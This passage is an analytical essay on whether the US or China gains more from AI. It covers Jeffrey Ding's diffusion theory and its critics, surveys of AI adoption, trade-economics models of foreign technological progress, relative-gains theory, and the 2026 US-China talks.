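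Followers would also benefit from cheap engineering and reorganisation. If they stayed only months behind the leader, competition would soon bring down the price of everything AI could do. Profit would then move to whatever remained scarce, such as electricity, chip factories, operating licences or customers' trust. The company that built the best model might own very little of what was scarce.

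## Does national power come from inventing AI or from spreading its use?

A country can gain from a technology even if its own companies earn little from inventing it, because every business that uses it well adds to national output. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first to invent a technology matters less for national power than most leaders think. His book has attracted attention from Microsoft and from the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race* (2025).

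### Two theories of how technology makes countries powerful

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a major invention creates a few fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles, steel or semiconductors. According to the theory, the country that nearly monopolises innovation in those industries becomes the leading economic power.

Ding's alternative, diffusion theory, is that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* (2024) compares leading-sector theory to a sprint and diffusion theory to a marathon. According to leading-sector theory, the largest effects come soon after the invention, in a handful of industries, and governments should support basic research and brilliant individuals. According to diffusion theory, the effects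 build up over decades in nearly every industry, and governments should educate large numbers of people, especially engineers.

How widely a technology spreads could matter more than how much it improves any one industry. If a new industry that makes up 5% of an economy doubles its productivity, national output rises by 5%. A technology that makes workers only 10% more productive, but across 80% of the economy, raises output by 8%.

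Ding argues that some countries spread a technology faster because of what he calls skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, universities, training schemes and technical associations that give many people the engineering skills the technology requires. In his words, "it is ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors, who matter most". In The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he explains that an engineering discipline turns scattered know-how into standard methods, so a company can adopt a technology without working everything out for itself. Links between universities and firms also help developers learn what users need and users learn what is coming, which makes each side less likely to wait for the other to invest. For AI, Ding recommends more ways to acquire engineering skills, such as community colleges and certificates (Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding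 on the Diffusion of AI Technology*).

### Three industrial revolutions

Ding tests the two theories on the industrial revolutions associated with steam, electricity and computers.

Britain's rise between about 1780 and 1840 fits leading-sector theory less well than its famous inventors and booming cotton industry suggest. British productivity and industrial output did not begin their steep rise until decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny, and France was also producing many of the major breakthroughs. Ding thinks Britain's advantage was that many ordinary people understood applied mechanics. Mechanics' institutes taught them in evening lectures, and trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. As a result, many different trades could adopt machinery.

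The second case, from 1870 to the First World War, is a better test of the theories. Germany led the world in chemistry, and the best American chemistry students went there for their doctorates. Under leading-sector theory, Germany should have become the productivity leader, but the United States did. Ding credits machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts, and the many mechanical engineers who could use them. Even in chemistry, Americans were better at spreading what Germans had discovered. Ding told The GW Hatchet, his university's student newspaper, that German universities dominated research but failed to create chemical engineering, a discipline that applies the same basic processes in many industries.

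Japan is the most useful case because it was expected to overtake the United States but never did. According to Ding, Japanese productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it, and by the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry. Then growth stalled. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he says that Japan kept pace with the United States in industries that made information technology but fell far behind in industries that used it heavily. The industries that use it include many services and make up a much larger part of a modern economy. Ding partly blames Japan's education ministry, which tried to control the teaching of software engineering centrally, while American universities could set their own courses.

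| Period | Leading-sector theory expects | Diffusion theory expects | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain gains quickly from cotton and iron | Britain gains slowly as many trades mechanise | Productivity rose decades after the main inventions |
| 1870–1914 | Germany gains most from its lead in chemicals | The United States gains most from machine tools and its many engineers | The United States became the productivity leader |
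| Late twentieth century | Japan overtakes the United States | The United States stays ahead by using computers more widely | Japanese growth stalled in the 1990s |

The cases count against the idea that leading a few new industries is enough. They are weaker evidence that diffusion was the cause, because these countries differed in many other ways. Britain had coal and an empire, and the United States had a huge home market. Ding also recognises that Germany overtook Britain in this period, so its strength in chemicals was not wasted. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book does not try to fully explain Britain's rise, only how technology contributed if technology drove it.

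In a statistical chapter, Ding looks beyond the great powers and finds that, across many countries, those with better training in software engineering also used computers more. This supports the first step in his argument, that skills lead to adoption. It does not test the second, that adoption leads to international power, because most countries in such a sample were never candidates for leadership. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since countries that use computers more need more software engineers and have good reason to train them.

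### What the critics say

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, collects four reviews of the book and Ding's replies. The reviewers mostly accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention, but they object to what the theory leaves out and question whether anyone can use it to make decisions.

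Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, thinks the theory works mainly in hindsight. A government would need to know in advance which technologies are general-purpose, and around the turn of the century many people wrongly expected nanotechnology to transform the economy. Ding replies that researchers can look for early signs in patents, since a general-purpose technology should appear in patents from many fields. He told The New Bazaar that patents citing machine learning come from a much wider range of fields than those citing biotechnology. He also proposes a simpler test. He considers AI more general than electric cars because advances in AI are changing the electric car industry, and not the other way around. That seems right for these two technologies, but the test would be harder to apply to AI and cheap energy, since each helps the other.

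Drezner's second complaint is that few politicians will have a reason to act if changes in which country leads begin decades before anyone can see them. Ding cites the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 American law that subsidises the semiconductor industry, as evidence that politicians sometimes do invest for the long term. He adds that leaders can learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to the supply of AI engineers in the United States.

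Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics", because Ding says little about who wins and loses when a technology spreads. Ding agrees that this needs more work and offers part of an answer. The benefits of diffusion are spread thinly over many people, while a policy that favours one industry gives a small group a strong reason to lobby for it. If so, governments will tend to spend too much on leading sectors even when they know this is a mistake.

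Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, of the University of California, Irvine, identify a more basic weakness in Ding's theory, which does not specify in advance which kinds of institution will spread a technology well. The reasoning risks being circular if a country's training system counts as good because the technology spread there. Ding concedes that the form has varied, from evening lectures in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third, but argues that these institutions all served to widen the supply of engineers. That argument makes the theory harder to refute than it should be. His measures of the number and variety of universities working on a technology are more useful here, because anyone can collect them before knowing which country will succeed.

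Wei and Solingen also want more attention paid to the world outside each country. Governments can block a technology at home, as the Trump administration has tried to do with renewable energy, and foreign suppliers can cut off a country's access to it. This omission is serious for AI because China depends on American chips.

David Kang, of the University of Southern California, offers a simpler explanation for Japan's failure to overtake the United States. Japan had far fewer people, and it avoided economic reforms for decades. China has about four times the American population, so its economy would match America's if its income per person reached a quarter of the American level.

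Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large, poor population uses up much of what it produces. He prefers the political scientist Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies a country's total output by its output per person. If both American figures are set at 1, a China with equal total output and a quarter of the output per person would score 0.25. To match the American score, China would need half of America's output per person, which would make its total output twice America's.

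Ding also says that China still has further to go than Japan did at its peak. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American figure and its total output 71%, whereas China's total output is now around 65%. But the two Japanese figures are inconsistent. Japan had about half of America's population, so output per person at 85% of the American level implies total output of about 43%. The 71% probably reflects an unusually strong yen. Ding's preferred measure multiplies total output by output per person. Adjusted for local prices, Japan's peak score relative to America's was about 0.43 × 0.85, or 0.37. China's economy is roughly a third larger than America's on this basis, and its output per person is about a third of America's, so its score is 1.33 × 0.33, or 0.44. China may therefore already be a stronger challenger than Japan ever was, even by Ding's preferred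 measure.

Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, asks what counts as successful adoption and who decides. A government may count the machines it has installed without knowing whether people use them well or maintain them. He illustrates this with a Russian story in which craftsmen skilfully fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea, which can then no longer dance. Ding does not answer Seow's questions in detail, although they matter a good deal for his comparison of the United States and China.

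### When a few users are enough

Ding's theory assumes that a technology has to reach millions of workplaces before it changes the balance of power. AI used for AI research might not need to spread that widely. If AI can improve AI, the first important adopters are a few laboratories that already have the skills, the chips and a strong reason to reorganise. Wei and Solingen raise a version of this possibility when they ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers and copying itself.

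In his 2024 interview with The New Bazaar, Ding called the idea of self-improving AI reasonable but still expected adoption to take decades, because people would have to monitor and deploy the systems and organisations would have to change how they work. He told The GW Hatchet not to expect significant productivity gains before 2030. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has accelerated weakens his point about monitoring and deployment, because it shows a large effect where slow national adoption was no obstacle. The finding is not evidence about hospitals or building firms, so his point about organisational change still stands. Better AI could shorten the delay by doing some of the reorganising, if managers trusted it with the job.

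War is another possible exception. *Engines of Power*, a 2023 article by Ding and Allan Dafoe, examines how general-purpose technologies affect armed forces. According to Ding's summary in *Research*, it argues that most theories of military innovation focus on narrow inventions, such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers. Electricity changed armies more slowly and more broadly, partly by making the industries behind them more productive. If AI works like electricity, it will favour the country with the strongest industrial base in AI, and a lead of a few months will matter little.

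But some military uses of AI resemble nuclear weapons more than electricity. A single agency with a model that finds security flaws could attack a power grid without any help from the wider economy. Defence needs much broader adoption because thousands of companies must repair their systems. Diffusion theory could therefore hold for defence but not for attack. Ding (2023) told the Senate Intelligence Committee that his testimony was most relevant to economic competition and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security.

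Ding's theory and the winner-take-all argument are partly about different things. Ding explains how a country outgrows its rivals over several decades, while Aschenbrenner describes a country that uses a short lead to disarm its rivals before then. The historical cases cannot rule out this scenario, because none of the earlier technologies could do research on its own. But given those cases, the burden of proof is on anyone who expects an ordinary commercial lead to change the balance of power within a few years.

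### Does China have a diffusion deficit?

Jeffrey Ding argued in 2023 that most assessments overrated China's technological power because they looked at research spending, papers and patents. His essay *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce things that are new to the world, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through the economy. In *Jeffrey Ding Testimony* (2023), a statement to a commission of Congress, he applied the distinction to China. Its average world ranking was about 14th on international indicators of innovation and about 47th on indicators of diffusion.

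Ding also counted universities with at least one researcher who had recently published at a leading AI conference. He found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. The count is a sensible measure of how widely a country can teach AI, but it doesn't measure how many students each university trains. The world rankings are less useful for comparing two great powers, because small, rich countries such as Singapore and Denmark can push China down the list without being rivals for leadership. Both sets of figures predate the spread of strong, free Chinese models. In Sinica's podcast interview *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion*, Ding is asked whether open models and powerful technology companies are now closing the gap.

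Free models remove one cost of adoption, but companies still need people who can connect a model to their records, check its work and change the jobs around it. Ding considers this the hardest part of adoption. American companies can also download the same models.

Ding advises Washington to spend less effort on stopping innovations from leaking to China and more on promoting adoption at home. Chris Wellisz, reviewing the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, draws the same lesson about education and training (Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow’s Electricity*). In the China Leadership Monitor interview, Ding criticises the export controls on chips as an attempt to monopolise innovation. This criticism is stronger against secrecy than against chip controls, because companies need chips to run AI as well as to invent it. A chip shortage therefore also slows diffusion, and someone who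 accepts Ding's theory could support the controls for that reason.

### China's adoption policy in practice

China's government now puts adoption at the centre of its AI policy. Its "Artificial Intelligence+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach a "penetration rate" of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The plan does not explain how officials should calculate this rate, so a phone with an AI assistant that its owner never opens could count as much as a redesigned production line.

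Ding expects central direction to work for technologies like high-speed rail, where the state can decide on a network and build it. He thinks it works much less well for general-purpose technologies, because small and medium-sized businesses have to find their own uses for them. He cites as a warning the Soviet Union, which could produce impressive inventions but lacked the decentralised markets that would have spread them. He also contrasts China's attempt to introduce an AI degree across its universities with the American system, where one university can open a school of AI and another can add the subject to its computer science courses.

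China's experience so far gives Ding's theory some support. Local governments rushed to build data centres for AI, and in March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese reports that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was going unused. Many cities have since offered vouchers that help smaller firms pay for computing, which fits the theory better because the firms choose how to use the capacity. In early 2025 the industry ministry counted more than 30,000 "basic-level" smart factories but only about 230 at its top level, called "excellence". China has roughly half a million industrial companies large enough for its statisticians to track, and the basic-level factories equal only about 6% of that number.

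### Why the surveys disagree

A 2024 survey for the American software company SAS found that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, compared with 65% of American ones. If China had a large diffusion deficit in AI, the American figure should have been higher than the Chinese one.

The SAS survey covered 1,600 people worldwide who helped decide their organisation's AI or data strategy, and organisations that employ such people are more likely than most to use AI. The survey also counted trials as use. In the United States, 24% said their organisation had fully implemented generative AI, compared with 19% in China. Chinese organisations may have been quicker to try the technology but slower to make it part of their normal work. This is close to what Ding would predict, but a five-point difference in managers' self-reports is weak evidence.

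The US Census Bureau surveys a much broader sample of businesses, most of them small. In mid-2025 about 9% said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the figure rose to roughly 18% by the turn of the year. Two surveys of American organisations produced figures of 65% and 9%, a far larger difference than SAS found between the United States and China, so a Chinese figure from one kind of survey cannot be compared with an American figure from the other.

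Surveys of individuals have the same problem. China's official internet agency counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or about 43% of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. Microsoft estimated that only about 16% of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. But Microsoft based its estimates on data from its own products, which cover China poorly because most people there use Chinese apps. The Chinese count is probably closer to the number of people who have tried the technology, but it does not show whether they use it for work.

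None of these surveys measures the share of work that involves AI, which is what Ding's theory is about. Suppose 80% of firms in one country use AI for 5% of their tasks, while 60% of firms in another use it for 15%. If all the firms are the same size, AI is involved in 4% of the work in the first country and 9% in the second, although the first has more adopters.

Robots are easier to count, and China installs far more of them. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half of the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000. Part of the difference comes from the size of Chinese manufacturing. China had 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2023 and the United States had 295, a ratio of 1.6 to one, compared with almost nine to one for the 2024 installations.

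Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and use little or no AI, so they are better evidence of China's ability to automate than of its use of AI. Still, a factory that already has robots, sensors and engineers can add AI more easily than one where people work by hand. China's automation also counts against the idea that its firms are generally slow to adopt new technology. But Japan also excelled at factory automation, and it fell behind in the industries that used computers to provide services. Comparing how much work AI does in Chinese and American banks, shops, hospitals and offices would test Ding's claim much better than counting robots again.

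## Does AI progress in one country make the other richer or poorer?

A country that is good at putting new technology to work can use its rival's inventions as well as its own. But the rival's progress can also help it take the country's export customers or fund better weapons. Economists have studied the effects on income since David Ricardo wrote about trade two centuries ago. They mostly find that a foreign advance raises a country's income, though they can also describe when it lowers it. For security reasons, a government may still regret an advance that made its country richer if the rival gained more.

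### How a foreign advance helps

The simplest benefit is lower prices, which American companies get by building on free Chinese models. Methods also spread, as when Nvidia adopted DeepSeek's training method, GRPO. A richer China also buys more from abroad where neither government blocks the sale. Scientific results cross borders too. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*, a July 2026 article from an American think tank, gives the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that speeds up the search for drugs by predicting the structure of proteins. A drug found this way can treat patients in both countries.

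*International R&D Spillovers* (Coe and Helpman, 1993; published in a journal in 1995) is the best-known attempt to measure what countries gain from one another's research. Coe and Helpman used data from 1971 to 1990 on 22 countries, nearly all of them rich. For each country, they estimated a stock of research from businesses' past R&D spending. They then calculated a foreign stock, the average of its trading partners' stocks, weighted by how much it imported from each. A country that bought 60% of its imports from a partner with a stock of 1,000 and 40% from one with a stock of 300 would have a foreign stock of 720.

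They then looked for a long-run relationship between these stocks and total factor productivity. A later article, Coe, Helpman and Hoffmaister (2008), *International R&D Spillovers and Institutions*, reports the result of the simplest version:

log(productivity) = constant + 0.097 × log(domestic stock) + 0.092 × log(foreign stock).

A 10% larger stock of foreign R&D is associated with about 0.9% higher productivity. Coe and Helpman calculated that trading partners received about a quarter of the worldwide benefits of R&D in the seven largest economies. Innovating companies keep only a small share of the value they create, but by this estimate their home countries kept about three quarters of the benefits.

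Research and productivity both tend to rise over time, so they can appear related even if neither affects the other. Statistical methods for ruling this out were still being developed in 1995. When Kao and colleagues applied newer methods to the same data in 1999, their preferred estimate showed no significant effect of foreign research. In 1998, the economist Wolfgang Keller found that weighting foreign research randomly worked about as well as weighting it by real import shares, which suggested that the knowledge might not spread through trade. Coe and colleagues answered both objections with newer methods and data on 24 countries up to 2004. Their estimate for foreign research rose from 0.092 to 0.213, although it was lower once they accounted for years of schooling. Weights based on imports also did better than equal weights.

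Combining countries in one calculation assumes that leaders and followers learn equally from abroad, which may not be true of the United States. Luintel and Khan, in *Are International R&D Spillovers Costly for the United States?*, analysed ten countries separately from 1965 to 1999 and found that foreign research appeared to lower American productivity. They suggest that rivals who caught up took market share from American firms. But the American estimate uses only 35 yearly observations, and for about half of that period American productivity stagnated, possibly for other reasons, while research abroad grew quickly. It seems safer to conclude that a leader has less to learn from followers than they have to learn from it. The citations in American and Chinese AI patents fit that pattern, although none of the spillover studies includes China.

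### How a foreign advance can do harm

Under free trade, a rival's progress can leave a country permanently poorer, as Samuelson (2004) showed in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*. In his example, the United States has 100 workers, who can each make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, who can each make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income on each good. A country's real income is the square root of the product of the quantities it consumes of the two goods.

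Without trade, each country puts half its workers on each good. The United States makes 100 of good 1 and 25 of good 2, so its income is √(100 × 25) = 50. China makes 25 and 100, so its income is also 50. With trade, the United States makes only good 1 and China makes only good 2, where its workers are less far behind. Together they produce 200 units of each good and swap half, so each country consumes 100 of both and has an income of 100.

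Now suppose Chinese workers become four times as productive at making good 2, which China exports. China makes 800 units, and the price of good 2 falls to a quarter of its old level. The 100 units of good 1 that Americans sell now buy 400 units of good 2, and both countries' incomes double to 200.

Suppose instead that Chinese workers become 16 times as productive in good 1, the American export. They can now make 0.8 units of it, four times as much as they can make of good 2. American workers have the same ratio, so neither country gains from trading. The United States goes back to making both goods itself, and its income falls to 50.

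| | American income | Chinese income |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 | 50 |
| Free trade | 100 | 100 |
| Free trade, China improves in its own export | 200 | 200 |
| Free trade, China improves in America's export | 50 | 200 |

China does equally well from either improvement, but the United States ends up only a quarter as rich after China improves in good 1 as after the other improvement. Before China improved in good 1, Americans could trade one unit of it for one unit of good 2. Afterwards, they can get at most a quarter of a unit.

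Americans cannot lose more than they had gained from trade, because they can always make both goods themselves. The loss also reverses if China pulls far enough ahead. With another fourfold rise in Chinese productivity in good 1, the United States would start exporting good 2 and its income would return to 100. In this example, Americans do worst when China has become most like the United States.

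Samuelson also gave a milder version, in which both countries make a third good and China doubles its productivity in it. The United States stops making that good and its income falls by 21%, even though the two countries trade more. He did not conclude that the United States should impose tariffs, which he thought could easily do more harm than the loss they were meant to prevent.

Chinese progress in AI could make the United States richer or poorer. If AI makes Chinese batteries and machines cheaper, American exports buy more imports. But better Chinese models compete with an American export. Even then, most of the income that American companies lose may stay in the country. Suppose they earn 100 from American customers and 40 from foreign ones, and Chinese competition halves their prices. The companies lose 70, but their American customers save 50 of that. The country loses only the 20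 that foreigners no longer pay, and it gains something from the extra use that lower prices encourage. The companies would have less to spend on research, though, which could cost the country more later. The same reasoning applies to China, since American robots that could do the work of Chinese factories would threaten its main exports.

### Conflicting interests

Gomory, in *Inherent Conflict in International Trade*, summarises his work with the economist William Baumol on a more general version of this problem. Instead of following one invention, they varied the productivity of every industry in two countries and plotted all the possible results. World output is highest when both countries are good at many things. A country's income is its share of that output, so its best position is to have more than half of a total that is somewhat below the maximum. These invented numbers show the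 pattern for two countries of similar size:

| China's share | World output | American income | Chinese income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 99 | 11 |
| 25% | 144 | 108 | 36 |
| 50% | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| 75% | 144 | 36 | 108 |

China's rise from 10% to 25% makes both countries richer. Its rise from 25% to 50% adds to world output but leaves the United States worse off by 28. An advanced country's ideal trading partner is therefore productive in a few goods, such as farm products, and makes little else. This leaves the partner poorly off, so each country has reason to want an outcome the other should resist.

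The table assumes that technology stays fixed, but AI may change it. If AI raised world output by half at every share, the United States would have 120 with a 50% share, more than the 108 it had with a 75% share before the increase. A country can therefore become richer even as its share falls, if total output grows fast enough.

### Countries and companies

Whether losses like those Samuelson described are large is an empirical question. *Competitiveness* (Krugman, 1994) examined it ten years before Samuelson, when many Americans feared Japan, in reply to politicians who compared a country to a company in a global market. Coca-Cola and Pepsi are almost pure rivals because their workers buy very little of each other's products. Large economies are also each other's customers and suppliers, and they produce mostly for their own people. American exports were then only about 10% of output.

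Krugman accepted that foreign competition could in principle lower a country's living standards by forcing it to sell its exports for less and less. To test this, he compared growth in American output per hour with growth in what that output could buy, including imports. From 1959 to 1973 the two grew at almost the same rate, 1.85% and 1.87% a year. From 1973 to 1990, output per hour grew 0.73% a year and its purchasing power grew 0.65%. Worse terms of trade therefore slowed growth in purchasing power by about 0.08 percentage points a year, or 1.4% over 17 years. Slower productivity growth at home reduced it far more.

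This is the right test for the harm Samuelson described, but its data end before China became a major exporter. ITIF (2011) replied that countries do compete, above all in innovation, and that the United States had ranked last among 40 countries and regions in improving its innovation competitiveness. That ranking does not show that other countries' progress made Americans poorer. Krugman also accepted that countries may be rivals for status and power, which his figures do not measure.

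Samuelson's result also depends on there being few countries. Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014) tested it in *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, using a model of 75 economies and 19 manufacturing industries. They compared two ways for China to grow by the same average amount. If China's productivity grew at the same rate in every industry, other countries gained only 0.01% on average. If China caught up most in its weakest industries, as in Samuelson's harmful case, other countries gained 0.42%. The United States and other rich countries also did much better in the second case.

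China was already good at things many countries do well, such as making clothes, and weak in things few countries do well, such as making computers, so progress in the weak areas gave the world more of what was scarce. In the paper's simpler theoretical model, Americans benefit more from China the less it resembles all of America's suppliers combined, including American firms. Suppose the United States scores 4 for technology in software and 1 in clothing, while a third country with equal costs scores 1 and 4. Together they score 5 in each, so China is least useful to Americans when it is equally good at both. Americans gain if China then shifts towards software, even if it ends up with the same mix as the United States.

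AI models are a harder case because almost all the suppliers are American or Chinese. Without a large group of other countries to change the average, the result moves back towards Samuelson's. Users everywhere would still gain from more competition, but American exporters would bear more of the cost.

### What happened when China grew

The overall effects of earlier Chinese growth on other countries' incomes were probably small. Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A global view of productivity growth in China*, estimated how China's productivity growth between 1995 and 2007 affected real incomes elsewhere through trade. No country in their sample gained or lost more than 0.2% in total. Di Giovanni and colleagues estimated an average gain of 0.13% from China's participation in world trade, with losses in nine of 75 countries. An IMF working paper, *China's Economic Growth* (2010), found significant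 benefits that had spread beyond Asia. It compared growth rates across countries, so its estimates could include effects that the trade models leave out, but also growth that came from causes China and other countries shared.

A small national effect can hide large local ones. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared American areas whose industries faced different amounts of Chinese competition. To separate China's growing strength from changes in American demand, they used Chinese exports to other rich countries. The more exposed areas had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people on benefits. *The China Syndrome* attributes about a quarter of the 1990–2007 fall in American manufacturing employment to Chinese imports. Comparing areas can reveal local harm, but it misses gains that reach every area, such as lower prices.

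Trade with China brought the United States substantial gains. Xavier Jaravel and Erick Sager estimated in 2019 that each percentage-point increase in China's share of the American market for a product lowered consumer prices by about 1.9%. The same year, Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro modelled jobs, prices and migration together and concluded that Chinese competition had eliminated about 550,000 American manufacturing jobs but left the country better off overall.

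Suppose cheaper imports are worth 1 to each of 1,000 people, while ten of them lose 50 each from their wages. The country gains 500 overall, but those ten people are much poorer unless the others compensate them. Samuelson complained that economists often said winners could compensate losers without showing that the winners ever did.

Researchers disagree about whether Chinese competition made Western firms more innovative. Nicholas Bloom, Mirko Draca and John Van Reenen studied firms in twelve European countries and found that those facing more Chinese imports filed more patents and used more information technology. They attributed about 14% of Europe's technological upgrading from 2000 to 2007 to this competition. In 2020, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and two colleagues found that Chinese competition reduced patenting and research spending in the United States, especially among less profitable firms.

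Both results could be right, since they come from different continents, industries and methods. A profitable firm near the frontier can try to escape competition by inventing something new, while a weak one may have to cut research to survive. If this also holds for AI, competition from Chinese models would push the richest American laboratories to work harder and drive some smaller ones out of the market.

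The comparison with AI is also limited because Chinese factories took over work that American factories had been doing, whereas AI can replace an American call-centre worker whether the model comes from Hangzhou or San Francisco. Keeping out Chinese AI would protect American AI companies much more than the people whose jobs AI can do.

### When the rival's gain is a threat

Income figures leave out what a rival might do with its gains. A simple way to include this is to value an advance at a country's own gain minus ψ (psi) times its rival's gain. If an AI advance brings a gain of 10 to the United States and 8 to China, its value to the United States is 10 − 8ψ.

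| ψ | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| 1 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 8 − 10 = −2 |

China would prefer to block the advance once ψ exceeds 0.8, even though doing so would forfeit a gain of 8. The United States could sometimes prevent this by sharing more. At ψ = 0.9 the advance is worth −1 to China, but if the United States hands over 1 unit, each country gains 9 and values the result at 0.9. At ψ = 1 no transfer can satisfy both, because one side's gain in value is the other's loss.

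Political scientists argued about such cases in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco set out one side in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that because no world government protects states from one another, their basic aim in any relationship is to stop others from gaining on them. He therefore expected them to turn down many deals that would make everyone richer.

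Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that this could prevent cooperation between two states but argued that it mattered much less among many. For example, suppose ψ is 1 and each country compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. If a third country gains nothing from the advance, the rivals' average is 4 for the United States and 5 for China. The advance is then worth 6 to the United States and 3 to China, the same as in the two-country case with ψ at 0.5. If eight other countries gain nothing, it is worth about 9.1 and 6.9. Those countries fall behind, which gives them a reason to make deals of their own.

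In a later exchange (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realists' arguments. Snidal offered a further proof without the disputed assumptions. His result probably applies less to the United States and China than to most countries, since each regards the other as its main rival. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains could affect cooperation when a few states dominate. Other countries matter more in trade. If China refuses an American technology that Europe, India and Japan accept, China falls behind all of them.

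Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* argues that a state interested only in its own welfare would still worry about a rival's gain if the rival could use it to attack. Suppose China gains 8 from an AI advance, but America's larger gain adds a 10% risk of a defeat in which China would lose 50. The advance is then worth 8 − 5 = 3 to China. If the added risk is 20%, it is worth 8 − 10 = −2. These are the same values as at ψ = 0.5 and ψ = 1, although here China does not mind American prosperity in itself. If both countries would lose too much from a war to start one, the added risk is close to zero and China can accept the advance.

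This is the more useful way to think about AI because it makes ψ something that evidence can change rather than a matter of taste. Nuclear weapons lower ψ by making war ruinous, so an AI system that could disable them would raise it. A race in which coming second was dangerous, as well as less profitable, would also raise it. ψ can also vary by use, from near zero for a medical scanner to near 1 for a tool that breaks into power grids. That favours narrow restrictions over broad ones, but narrow restrictions are hard to draw when the same model can do both jobs.

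### Which countries gain most from AI?

Forecasts for particular countries are still very uncertain. CFR says no one can predict with much confidence who will benefit most, and it lists the conditions that matter instead of ranking countries. Estimates for the United States alone vary widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. In late 2025 Anthropic, which sells AI, estimated that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in output per worker, or about 20% over a decade. The difference between the two measures is too small to explain a thirtyfold gap. This uncertainty is much larger than any likely difference between the American and Chinese gains.

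The United States is in the stronger position to sell AI. A RAND study of 135 countries, cited by CFR, found that American models received 93% of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025. DeepSeek's R1 had raised China's share to 13% within two months, but that share then settled at around 6%. These figures exclude models that companies download and run themselves, where China is strongest.

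China may need the productivity gains from AI more than the US does. Its government wants to double output per person between 2020 and 2035. CFR says this requires growth of almost 4.2% a year from 2026, with a shrinking workforce. But the chip shortage limits how fast China can put AI to use.

Some smaller countries could gain more in proportion to their size. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the heaviest users of generative AI in Microsoft's figures for late 2025, while the United States ranked 24th. Poor countries are likely to gain least. High-income countries have 17% of the world's people but receive 91% of venture capital for AI, according to World Bank figures quoted by CFR. In a 2025 IMF model, AI's effect on growth could be more than twice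 as large in advanced economies as in low-income ones. The United States and China could both gain while the poorest countries fall further behind them.

Within each country, how the gains are divided depends on who owns the companies and who does work that AI can replace. CFR cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas showing that American employment had grown by about 2.5% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, while employment in computer systems design and related services had fallen by 5%. Employment in the 10% of industries most exposed to AI had fallen by only 1%. American employers can change staff and wages quickly, so the United States may get the productivity gains sooner and suffer more disruption. Europe's stronger job protection would probably slow both the gains and the disruption.

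*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that AI will take over any work whose results someone can measure, however much training it used to require, and that pay for that work will fall towards the cost of computing. Income would move to people who can check AI's work and accept liability for its mistakes, rather than to skilled workers in general. But people learn to check work by first doing it themselves, so firms that stop hiring beginners may later run short of people who can check it. The paper doesn't estimate these effects for any country, but its theory suggests that a free foreign model could be worth little to a country with too few people who can tell when the model's answers are wrong.

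## Could the two governments agree to slow down?

A government can expect AI to make its country richer and still want AI to develop more slowly because it fears a war or a loss of control. In 2026 the United States and China began regular talks about such dangers, but neither promised to slow down.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They may meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

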